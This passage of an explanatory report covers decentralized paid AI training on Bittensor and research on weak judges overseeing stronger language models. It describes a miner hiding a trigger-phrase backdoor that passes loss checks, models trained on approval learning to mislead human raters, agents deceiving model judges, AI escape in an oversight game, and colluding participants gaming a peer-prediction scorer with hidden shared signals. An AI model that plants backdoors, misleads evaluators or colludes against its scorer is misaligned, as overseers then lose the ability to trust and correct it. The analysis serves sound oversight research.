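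In a separate simulation, a miner that processed twice as much text got a higher rating, and one that had fallen three rounds behind got a lower one. These tests show that Gauntlet can detect extra effort and one common fault, but they did not include a miner that was trying to cheat.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI, the company that ran Subnet 3, then used Gauntlet for a much larger model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has about 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with the necessary hardware could join without approval, whereas similar projects had accepted only selected participants.

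An average of 24.4 miners submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. It could use at most 20, and the operators deliberately kept spare miners available. But the average number used was well below 20, so some of the rejected updates probably failed a check. At least 70 different accounts contributed during the run.

The comparison below uses the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers a wide range of academic and professional subjects. Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B on about 2 trillion tokens and released it in 2023.

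| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 |

Covenant-72B did better on two of the seven tests. A short final training phase on higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics, gave it the lead on MMLU by raising its score from 62.5 to 67.1. The two models also differ in their training text and methods, so the table can't isolate the effect of using anonymous, paid miners.

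LLaMA-2 was an old baseline by 2026. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Participation was open but expensive, because each miner needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which cost about $50 an hour according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. The same article reports that Macrocosmos later trained a 100-billion-parameter model with participants who each needed only one cheaper processor.

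Still, Covenant-72B is better evidence for paid checking than ORO's three races. The system paid strangers for thousands of rounds, used most of their submissions and produced a competent model that outsiders can download and test. The validators needed far less computing power to score updates than the miners had in total, because checking an update took much less work than producing one.

The run doesn't show how much of the success was due to Gauntlet, because Covenant AI didn't train a second model without it. The report also gives no count of attempts to cheat, and many miners may simply have run the software the operators supplied.

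The operators also had to keep adjusting the system. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a progress report from the run, reports that when miners became faster, the operators shortened the time allowed for processing. The shorter deadlines made the network more efficient but also gave miners a reason to hide improvements.

### Harmful updates that lower the loss

Gauntlet measures only whether an update improves predictions. A miner could submit an update that improves them but also gives the model a hidden flaw, such as writing insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain rare phrase. If the phrase appears in one document per million, a sample of 1,000 documents has about a 0.1% chance of containing it, so the update would improve predictions on nearly every sample and get a good score.

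The other checks wouldn't stop it either, because the miner could train on its assigned text, submit on time and keep its copy synchronized, as an honest, diligent miner would. Its reputation would also grow, making its later updates more likely to enter the model.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge in the Gauntlet paper that malicious behavior may escape the scoring system. Their main protection against sabotage is to rescale updates so that no miner can dominate a round with an extremely large one. This limits the damage from a crude attack, even before the validator has had time to lower the miner's rating. With 17 contributors, each miner would provide about 6% of the combined update. But a subtle attacker could repeat a small change over many rounds or run several accounts.

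Nobody has reported such an attack on Covenant-72B, and good benchmark scores couldn't rule one out. The miners' incentives resemble those in the theory of multitask work, where paying for a measured quality can draw effort away from an unmeasured one. But here a miner can do hidden harm without lowering the measured quality, so paying more for a lower loss would not discourage it.

Validators could measure a model's loss as accurately as anyone, but they could well be outmatched at finding hidden flaws. They would have to search for behavior they had no example of, in a model trained by people with a better idea of where to hide it.

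### Who can override the judges

On April 9, 2026, about a month after the Covenant-72B report, Covenant AI announced it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network while claiming not to run it, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people jointly hold the keys for upgrading the network, and Dare said Steeves effectively controlled this group.

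Dare also accused Steeves of suspending the flow of new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets, restricting the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, shutting down its subnet infrastructure, and selling large amounts of its subnets' tokens to pressure it.

Steeves denied the charges the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as writing that he could not suspend payments and had no privileges beyond those of other token holders. He said he had sold some of his tokens because the three subnets weren't running, and that the sales amounted to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts, which he described as honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the upgrade keys.

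Both men had money at stake. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that Dare sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or $10 million, within hours of his announcement. The main Bittensor token fell 15% in two hours. Many in the community accused Dare of cashing out at investors' expense, though some of his harshest critics thought his concerns about governance had merit.

Steeves's own account still shows that somebody can affect miners' pay without changing their scores. Each subnet's share of new tokens depends on how people stake across subnets, and Steeves agreed that his sales had changed the payments to Covenant AI's subnets. A large holder therefore needs only money, not special access, to reduce what a subnet's miners earn, however good their work is and however carefully the validators judge it.

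A subnet's owner also has power over judging, because the owner writes the software that validators use. In Gauntlet's 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the most stake alone chose which miners' updates entered the model, although several validators could help determine the miners' pay. Yuma Consensus protects against a minority of validators who inflate scores, but not against an owner who changes the test or an administrator who changes the network's rules.

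The dispute provides no evidence that anybody falsified a score in the Covenant-72B run, but it does show how quickly the rules can change. TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* reports that Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 four days after Covenant AI left, with a new name and a new contest. Miners now try to beat the current best model, and whoever has the lowest loss on 10,000 samples receives the whole reward until another miner does better. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) had listed winner-takes-all rewards among the core problems of an earlier training contest on Subnet 9.

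Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports on a 70-day competition on the rebuilt subnet, from June 2 to August 10, 2026. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 duels, but the best model was the 191st winner, not the last. A challenger had to show a statistically robust improvement to win, but even a test that wrongly passes only 1% of inferior challengers would let about 20 of them win in that many duels. Some later winners may also have improved on the duel's samples without improving more generally.

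According to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*, Covenant AI continued to receive 18% of the new tokens after it left because nobody could replace a subnet's registered owner. Steeves proposed that token holders who lock up their tokens for longer should get more say in who owns a subnet, starting with Covenant AI's three former subnets.

TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* describes the change as part of a plan to dissolve the Opentensor Foundation and move its powers into the network's own rules. Token holders could lock tokens as soon as the upgrade arrived, but they couldn't take over a subnet until someone with administrative control of the blockchain enabled takeovers with a separate command.

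## Controlled tests of weak judges on stronger language models

Controlled experiments can show how often an outmatched judge is wrong, which Bittensor's records rarely show. Researchers limit a judge's time, information or ability, then count its mistakes.

### Training a model on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on scores that imitate human approval. In a reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. One version learned from a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another from one based on Chatbot Arena votes. In a programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

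Thirty-five freelancers with access to the story then judged the arguments, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had three minutes per argument and ten per program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which outputs came from a model that had undergone the training.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted before and after training |
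|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, raters would have done better after the training by tossing a coin.

Reduced effort by raters doesn't explain the decline. They used their full three minutes on arguments from both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The training score also mattered, since models trained on the true answers became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong.

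In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the training setup may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the training code cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the model usually couldn't find the answer, and the reward models saw none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to the model and the reward models, and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose with the reward. They repeated only the Arena version of the experiment, without human raters.

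Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in training software. They had withheld the story from one reward model on purpose, because a rater with little time can't check a long text either.

Raters did accept more wrong answers from these particular models, but the challenge makes the experiment weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. The reading task is better understood as an extreme case of a judge without information. The producer couldn't know the answer and the judge couldn't check it, so training could reward little except persuasiveness.

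*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar side effect. Training on feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### People who expect the AI to be right

Judges often start out believing a model is good, which can bias them in its favor. The two studies in *Confirmation bias* created this belief by telling participants that the model was right most of the time.

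In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Talking to a chatbot raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%. The chatbot's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all of them. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers, which made no significant difference overall but helped when the chatbot was wrong.

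Participants reached the right answer 72 times when the chatbot's own answer was wrong. In 40 of these cases, they caught the chatbot in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation. Both kinds of success depend on the model being inconsistent, and judges may find fewer contradictions in a more capable model's replies.

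The second study gave judges far more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer to each one and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. The half who also received research suggestions from GPT-4 scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%.

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They may have found support for some of its claims and taken this as support for its conclusion. Research had the same effect on later participants, who earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right. Ten other people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that some judges might do better if they formed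 a view before seeing the producer's answer.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could consult an unreliable chatbot scored higher than the chatbot alone and higher than they did without it. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes the data and finds that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Many may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't.

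That strategy can work without any skill at judging. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and accepts a 70%-accurate model's answers to the rest will score 79%, if the model is equally accurate on both sets of questions. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

### Explanations and feedback

Developers often show a model's reasoning to help people judge its answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps, using high school graduates and problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. About 25 people in each group judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict.

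| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discriminating power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

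Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but by the measure in the last column, the full reasoning helped just as much. The full reasoning led people to accept more right answers, while the arguments for and against also led them to reject more wrong ones. Rejecting wrong answers matters more when accepting one would do serious harm. But each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so even the largest difference in the last column could be due to chance.

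If the differences are real, they affect how large the penalty for faking must be. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that faking saves a producer 4 and the judge audits 5% of tasks. The penalty would have to exceed about 1,290 if judges saw only the answer, but about 385 if they saw arguments on both sides.

Judges can also learn from a producer's record if they are told which of its earlier answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whatever answer the experimenters assigned. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Students learned the right answer after each conversation.

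In the fifth conversation, GPT-4.5 always disagreed with the student's first answer. It changed the minds of 95% of students in the group where it had always been right in earlier conversations, 80% where it had been right half the time, and 61% where it had always been wrong. Students were unsure of their answers to this question, which may explain why so many accepted the answer of an assistant that had made four errors in a row.

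Feedback taught the students whom to trust, but it didn't make them better at assessing an argument. In the fifth conversation, GPT-4.5 succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. A good record also made students likely to accept the assistant's first mistake. When the assistant that had always been right argued for a false answer, 96% of students accepted it.

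Without feedback, even an assistant's track record stopped helping people. Jones and colleagues report that an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Many judges of AI work also lack feedback, because they consult a model about things they can't check.

### Debate and consultancy

Researchers have also tried to help weak judges by having a second model argue against the first. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares three arrangements in which language models act as judges. In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. In direct answering, the judge works alone. The tests covered nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the main debater and consultant,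 and four models of equal or lower ability were the judges.

Debate beat consultancy on every set, but this is a modest result because the experimenters had assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Debate's advantage over direct answering depended on why the judge was weak. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge hadn't seen, though judges who read the article themselves did at least as well. It gave little or no advantage when judges had all the information and lacked only skill, as in mathematics and logic.

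Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI models. Judges were equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong, so their discriminating power was about zero and no penalty based on their verdicts could have deterred bad work. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges did slightly worse if the answer was right but much better if it was wrong.

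*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an opponent helps judges who lack only skill. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the result, and a weaker model then judged whether the result was correct. The table compares the judges' scores with those in consultancy, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

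| Producer and critic | Judge | Tasks the producer can solve | Tasks the judge can solve | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | None |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | No significant gain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
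| Claude Opus 4.6 (logic) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less of their own checking when they had a critic. gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its sampled correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

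Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, so they can't rule out other explanations. The two pairs in which the critic failed to help used less capable models, and both logic pairs succeeded. Still, the pattern suggests that before relying on debate, a developer could test on sample tasks whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of argument changed almost no verdicts, so when the aim is to label answers, a single independent critique is a substitute that takes less computation. In the successful pairs, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critic's. The weak judge in effect adopted the stronger critic's verdict, which is safe only if the critic is honest. The experiment gave the critic no reason to mislead, and Elasky and colleagues didn't train any model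 on the resulting verdicts.

Another approach is to give the judge less to interpret. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes tests of judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters on records of deceptive behavior by AI agents in the same size range. Larger agents deceived model judges more successfully, and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help the judges. But even the smallest judge assessed the largest agents accurately when it used formal verification, in which software proves or refutes precise statements. Formal verification restores the advantage of verifiable tasks, as long as somebody can state precisely what the agent should have done.

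### Oversight as a game with ratings

The debate experiments compare a handful of models. Engels and colleagues tried to predict how oversight changes as the capability gap grows. Besides the debates and sabotaged programs mentioned earlier, their Guards and Houdinis played two other games. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out from conversation which player is secretly eliminating them. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, and a third model decides what happens.

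Engels and colleagues used each model's Chatbot Arena score as its general rating and gave it separate ratings for its skill in each role of the oversight games. A model with a general rating 400 points higher than its opponent's should win 10 out of 11 Arena votes, but its win rate in oversight games may differ because general ability may help one side more than the other.

They estimated how much it helps by fitting lines to the game results. In their model, skill in a role stays flat until a player is capable enough to understand the game, then rises with general ability and eventually levels off.

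| Game | Estimated success of the overseer's side at a general gap of 400 points | Who benefits from greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges, but not debaters |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides, villagers more |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides, saboteurs more |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Monitors, but hardly the escaping AI |

A judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while a random player almost never wins the other three games. So although the figure for debate is much higher than the others, it is only an estimated 1.7 percentage points better than guessing at this gap.

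*Confirmation bias* raises another doubt about the debate result. The questions didn't get harder for more capable judges, so those judges may have done better because they already knew more of the answers rather than because they were better at evaluating arguments.

The percentages come from the fitted lines, not from counts of games won, and they assume that skill doesn't level off. The 10% figure for Backdoor Code is hard to reconcile with the actual games, in which even the strongest saboteurs won no more than about half the time against the weakest reviewers. That figure may therefore be too pessimistic, although the sabotage was simpler than real attacks.

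#### Overseeing in steps

The estimates also assume that overseers use a chain with the best number of steps. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Suppose that the Guard leads the Houdini by 400 points in a game when their general ability is equal, that skill in both roles rises one point per point of general ability, and that the final Houdini is 800 points stronger than the first Guard.

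| Number of steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 points | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier, but every one of them has to succeed, so adding steps eventually lowers the chance of overall success. Four steps work best here, and the chain still fails two times out of three. Engels and colleagues found that if the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, splitting the task doesn't help, and a single step appears to be best.

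The calculation treats the steps as independent and each model as fully trustworthy once it has been overseen. But an error that one overseer misses could make the next overseer worse at oversight.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

A weak judge may still be useful as a teacher. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong models on labels from much weaker ones, and the strong models usually became more accurate than their teachers. They called this *weak-to-strong generalization*. They measured it by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

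(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of the strong model when trained on true labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the same strong model would reach 90% with true labels, the student has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2, using a method that reinforced its own confident answers. Students trained as reward models did much worse, usually recovering only about a tenth of the gap. This is discouraging for open-ended work, which reward models often grade.

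The student can beat the teacher because it learned a lot in earlier training, and the labels mainly affect which of its abilities it uses. How well this works depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. If the teacher mislabels a random 30% of items, no pattern explains the errors, so a student that learns a general rule may ignore them and get nearly everything right. But if the mislabeled 30% are all the items of a recognizable kind, the student can learn the error as part of the rule and be wrong on the same items, however capable it is.

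Wen and colleagues' raters seem closer to the second case, since many of them were misled by the same kinds of persuasive argument. The strong model's training objective also differs. Burns and colleagues' students were trained to imitate labels, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a producer for whatever scores highly, including finding flaws in the judge that a student might ignore.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes using the weak model as a critic instead, so that the strong model learns from the weak model's comments on its attempts. On tests of reasoning and alignment, the strong models kept improving throughout training. A weak model that can't solve a problem or grade the whole answer may still identify a missing step, and the stronger model can work out how to fix it. This is consistent with the finding that a critic no better than the judge is of little use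 to the judge, because here the comments go to the stronger model.

### Judges that share blind spots

Developers often add more judges to compensate for a weak one. As with crowd workers, this works only if the judges make different mistakes, and two studies from 2025 found that language models often make the same ones. Kim and colleagues reported that when two models both answered a question on one leaderboard wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some agreement is expected, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Choosing judges from several companies may therefore add less diversity than it appears to.

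Suppose each judge on a panel is right 70% of the time. The table compares independent judges with judges who all fail on the same 20% of items and make independent mistakes on the rest.

| Size of panel | Accuracy of the majority, independent judges | Accuracy of the majority, judges with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

No number of extra judges can raise the last column above 80%.

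Goel and colleagues (2025) found that model judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for ability. Elasky and colleagues list a related problem, self-enhancement bias, as a known weakness of model judges. A producer can therefore outscore equally good competitors by making the same kinds of mistakes as its judge.

Similarity also limits the value of critics. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic was a copy of the producer and erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers. A critic from another company might catch some of these, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest it would miss many others. Peer prediction has the same problem, since its guarantees usually require mistakes to be independent.

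## Peer prediction applied to language models

Panels of model judges share blind spots because each judge has to decide whether an answer is good. Qiu and colleagues instead have the weak model read one model's answer and predict what a second model will say. The first model gets a higher reward if its answer improves the prediction.

In conference slides, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, because following the curve adds one rotation to the 3 given by the ratio of the radii. Somebody who knows this can guess that most people will give the more obvious answer, 3, but somebody who says 3 is unlikely to guess that anyone will say 4. A person who knows no geometry could therefore find the better solver by asking people to predict one another's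 answers.

But if the rule rewards people for predicting others and for being hard to predict, they can lie by answering the puzzle at random. The slides therefore introduce a third party, who makes all the predictions using only the answers.

### How the score works

Several models, the *participants*, answer each question. They are the producers, and a separate model called the *expert* takes the place of the judge. In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer, A_t, first without seeing the source's answer, A_s, and then after seeing it. The source earns

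log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t).

Suppose the target has answered 4, and the expert at first gives that answer a probability of 20%. If the source explains why the answer is 4, the expert raises the probability to 50%, and the source earns ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. If the source argues persuasively for 3, the expert lowers the probability to 10%, and the source earns ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69. Both rewards depend only on the expert's probabilities, so the expert doesn't have to decide whether the source or the target is right.

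The participants' answers in the experiments include their reasoning and often run to hundreds of words. The expert calculates the probability of the target's exact text, given three earlier questions and the participants' answers to them. Evaluating two participants on about 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 GPU hours, compared with 10 to 30 for having a model of similar size grade one participant directly.

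### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is, and that each participant has one personal answer to report or distort. Under these assumptions, honest answers and predictions form an equilibrium, and no one earns more in any other equilibrium.

The proof uses mutual information. When everyone is honest, a source's average score equals how much its answer reveals about the target's. Distorting an answer by a fixed rule can't make it reveal more, so lying can't raise the average score. But lying might not lower the score either, since participants who all wrote in a code that the expert understood would score as high as honest ones.

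The second theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided that everyone's beliefs come from the same population and two quantities are limited. One, I₀, measures how strongly one participant's answer can be associated with another's. The other, L₀, measures how far two sets of beliefs can differ about the probability of an answer. If the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

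where |A| is the number of possible answers, then with probability 1 − δ nobody can gain more than ε by being the only one to lie.

This can require a very large group. With I₀ + L₀ = 2, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1,474 participants and the same number of experts. If the possible answers are all texts of up to 1,000 characters, it gives more than a million of each. (The proof refers to a term with ε² in place of ε, which would make the numbers several times larger.) The experiments use about two to six participants and often a single expert, so their results have to be judged without relying on the proof.

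The second theorem also guarantees less than the first, because it doesn't show that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium. Neither theorem covers participants who collude.

### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects. An expert model with 0.135 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion, scored the answers. The researchers then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the deceptive model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

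The model regained most of its lost accuracy. It regained less when the researchers chose the pairs using direct grades from the same small model, or even from a 7-billion-parameter judge. Training an ordinary Llama on peer prediction scores had little effect, so the method seems to have restored honesty without adding much skill.

However, three of the four copies were honest and they were all the same model, so an answer could score well by resembling the honest majority. The researchers also scored the answers before this training began, so the model could not try new answers and learn what the expert rewarded. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the score would hold up against a producer trying to exploit it.

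### Why a weaker expert can work better

Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with direct judging by telling some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. They then measured how well each method's scores identified the honest copies. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally worked better as the size gap widened.

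They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who must predict what a defendant will say, with the help of an informant. An honest informant helps more, and a dishonest one does more damage, when the juror doesn't understand the subject and must rely on the informant. A juror who already understands the subject barely needs the informant.

In the puzzle, the weak expert moved from 20% to 50% after an honest explanation and to 10% after a deceptive one, a difference in reward of 1.61. If a stronger expert started at 90% and moved to 95% or 85%, the difference would be only 0.11. But the expert can't be too weak. If it understood nothing, it would make the same prediction with or without the source's answer, and every source would get zero reward.

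The results also vary in ways that size doesn't explain. The table covers pairs of Qwen2.5-7B models, one honest and one deceptive, where random scores would favor the honest model 50% of the time.

| Expert | Questions on which the honest model scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% |

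An operator who picked the 3-billion-parameter expert would have favored the deceptive model more than half the time. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidate experts on a few tasks with known answers. That requires some ground truth, and an expert that does well on those tasks may still fail on harder ones. Combining experts also helped, especially when the smaller ones had more weight.

### Honest answers and correct answers

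An honest model can still be wrong. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured how strongly scores correlated with correctness for individual answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
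| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

They attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, which limits the correlation even if the score separates right from wrong perfectly. But that limit is about 0.80 for a bell-shaped score and equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Under the same assumptions, a random right answer outscores a random wrong one about 61% of the time at a correlation of 0.19, and 41% of the time at −0.16.

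The score appears to track accuracy better when averaged over whole subjects. Across subjects and models, average score and average accuracy correlated at 0.50. The correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Subject averages can help compare models, since the model with the higher score in a subject also tended to be more accurate there. They are less useful for training, which requires knowing which of two answers to the same question is better.

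Shared mistakes may explain some of the poor results. Suppose 80% of participants answer a question correctly and 20% make the same mistake. If one participant makes it, the chance that another does too rises to 40%, because the mistake suggests that the question is misleading. An expert who knows these figures learns a lot from a wrong answer and little from a right one. Sources who make the mistake earn 0.105 on average, compared with 0.008 for those who answer correctly.

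Honesty is still each participant's best reply in this example, but wrong answers score higher than right ones. A stronger expert may be especially likely to score answers this way because it already expects the right answer, though Qiu and colleagues didn't test that explanation. A well-informed source could compete by giving the right answer and also describing the tempting mistake, which would help the expert predict the target as much as making the mistake would.

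### Deceptive majorities and shared signals

The scores also depend on the proportion of participants that are deceptive. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one copy was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even then, a copy that switched from honesty to deception on its own would generally have lowered its score. This agrees with the theory, but it is little help to an operator who has to choose between answers from a group that is already mostly deceptive.

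Qiu and colleagues recognized that the method might simply reward similarity to an honest majority, so they tested it with six participants: an honest and a deceptive version each of Mistral, Llama and Gemma, models from three companies. Weaker experts again told honest answers from deceptive ones better than stronger experts did. The same happened when the deceptive participant was a model from Wen, Zhong and colleagues that had learned to mislead people from training on approval, rather than one instructed to lie.

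These tests show that the method doesn't need an honest majority or identical honest models, but not that it can handle coordinated lies. True answers to a question tend to agree, while liars acting separately may invent different falsehoods. If the liars settled on one falsehood, their answers would predict one another too.

The tests also don't show whether participants can earn money from a signal that takes little effort to produce. A constant habit, such as always using bullet points, should earn little. The expert sees three of the target's earlier answers before making either prediction, so both predictions account for the habit and the subtraction removes it. A signal that changes from question to question is harder to remove.

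Suppose capable participants choose between two opening phrases using a calculation on the question's text that is too complicated for the expert. Without the source's answer, the expert gives each phrase a 50% chance. If the expert can tell from earlier examples that participants' phrases always match, seeing the source's answer makes it almost certain, and the source earns nearly ln 2, or 0.69, for the phrase alone. With ten independent signals of this kind, the source would earn nearly 6.9. A wide capability gap makes this easier because the participants can agree on more things that the expert can't predict.

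The first theorem doesn't rule this out. It assumes each participant has only one personal answer to report, so it doesn't address the objection from Gao and colleagues about second signals.

The opposite problem arises when only one participant has a piece of information. It doesn't help the expert predict anyone else, so reporting it earns nothing. A model that was the only one to find the flaw in a popular argument would have no reason to mention it. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues propose making the group large and diverse, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one who knows something. They hope this will also discourage collusion, but they call these measures heuristics and say they are dissatisfied with them.

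### Paying for written reviews

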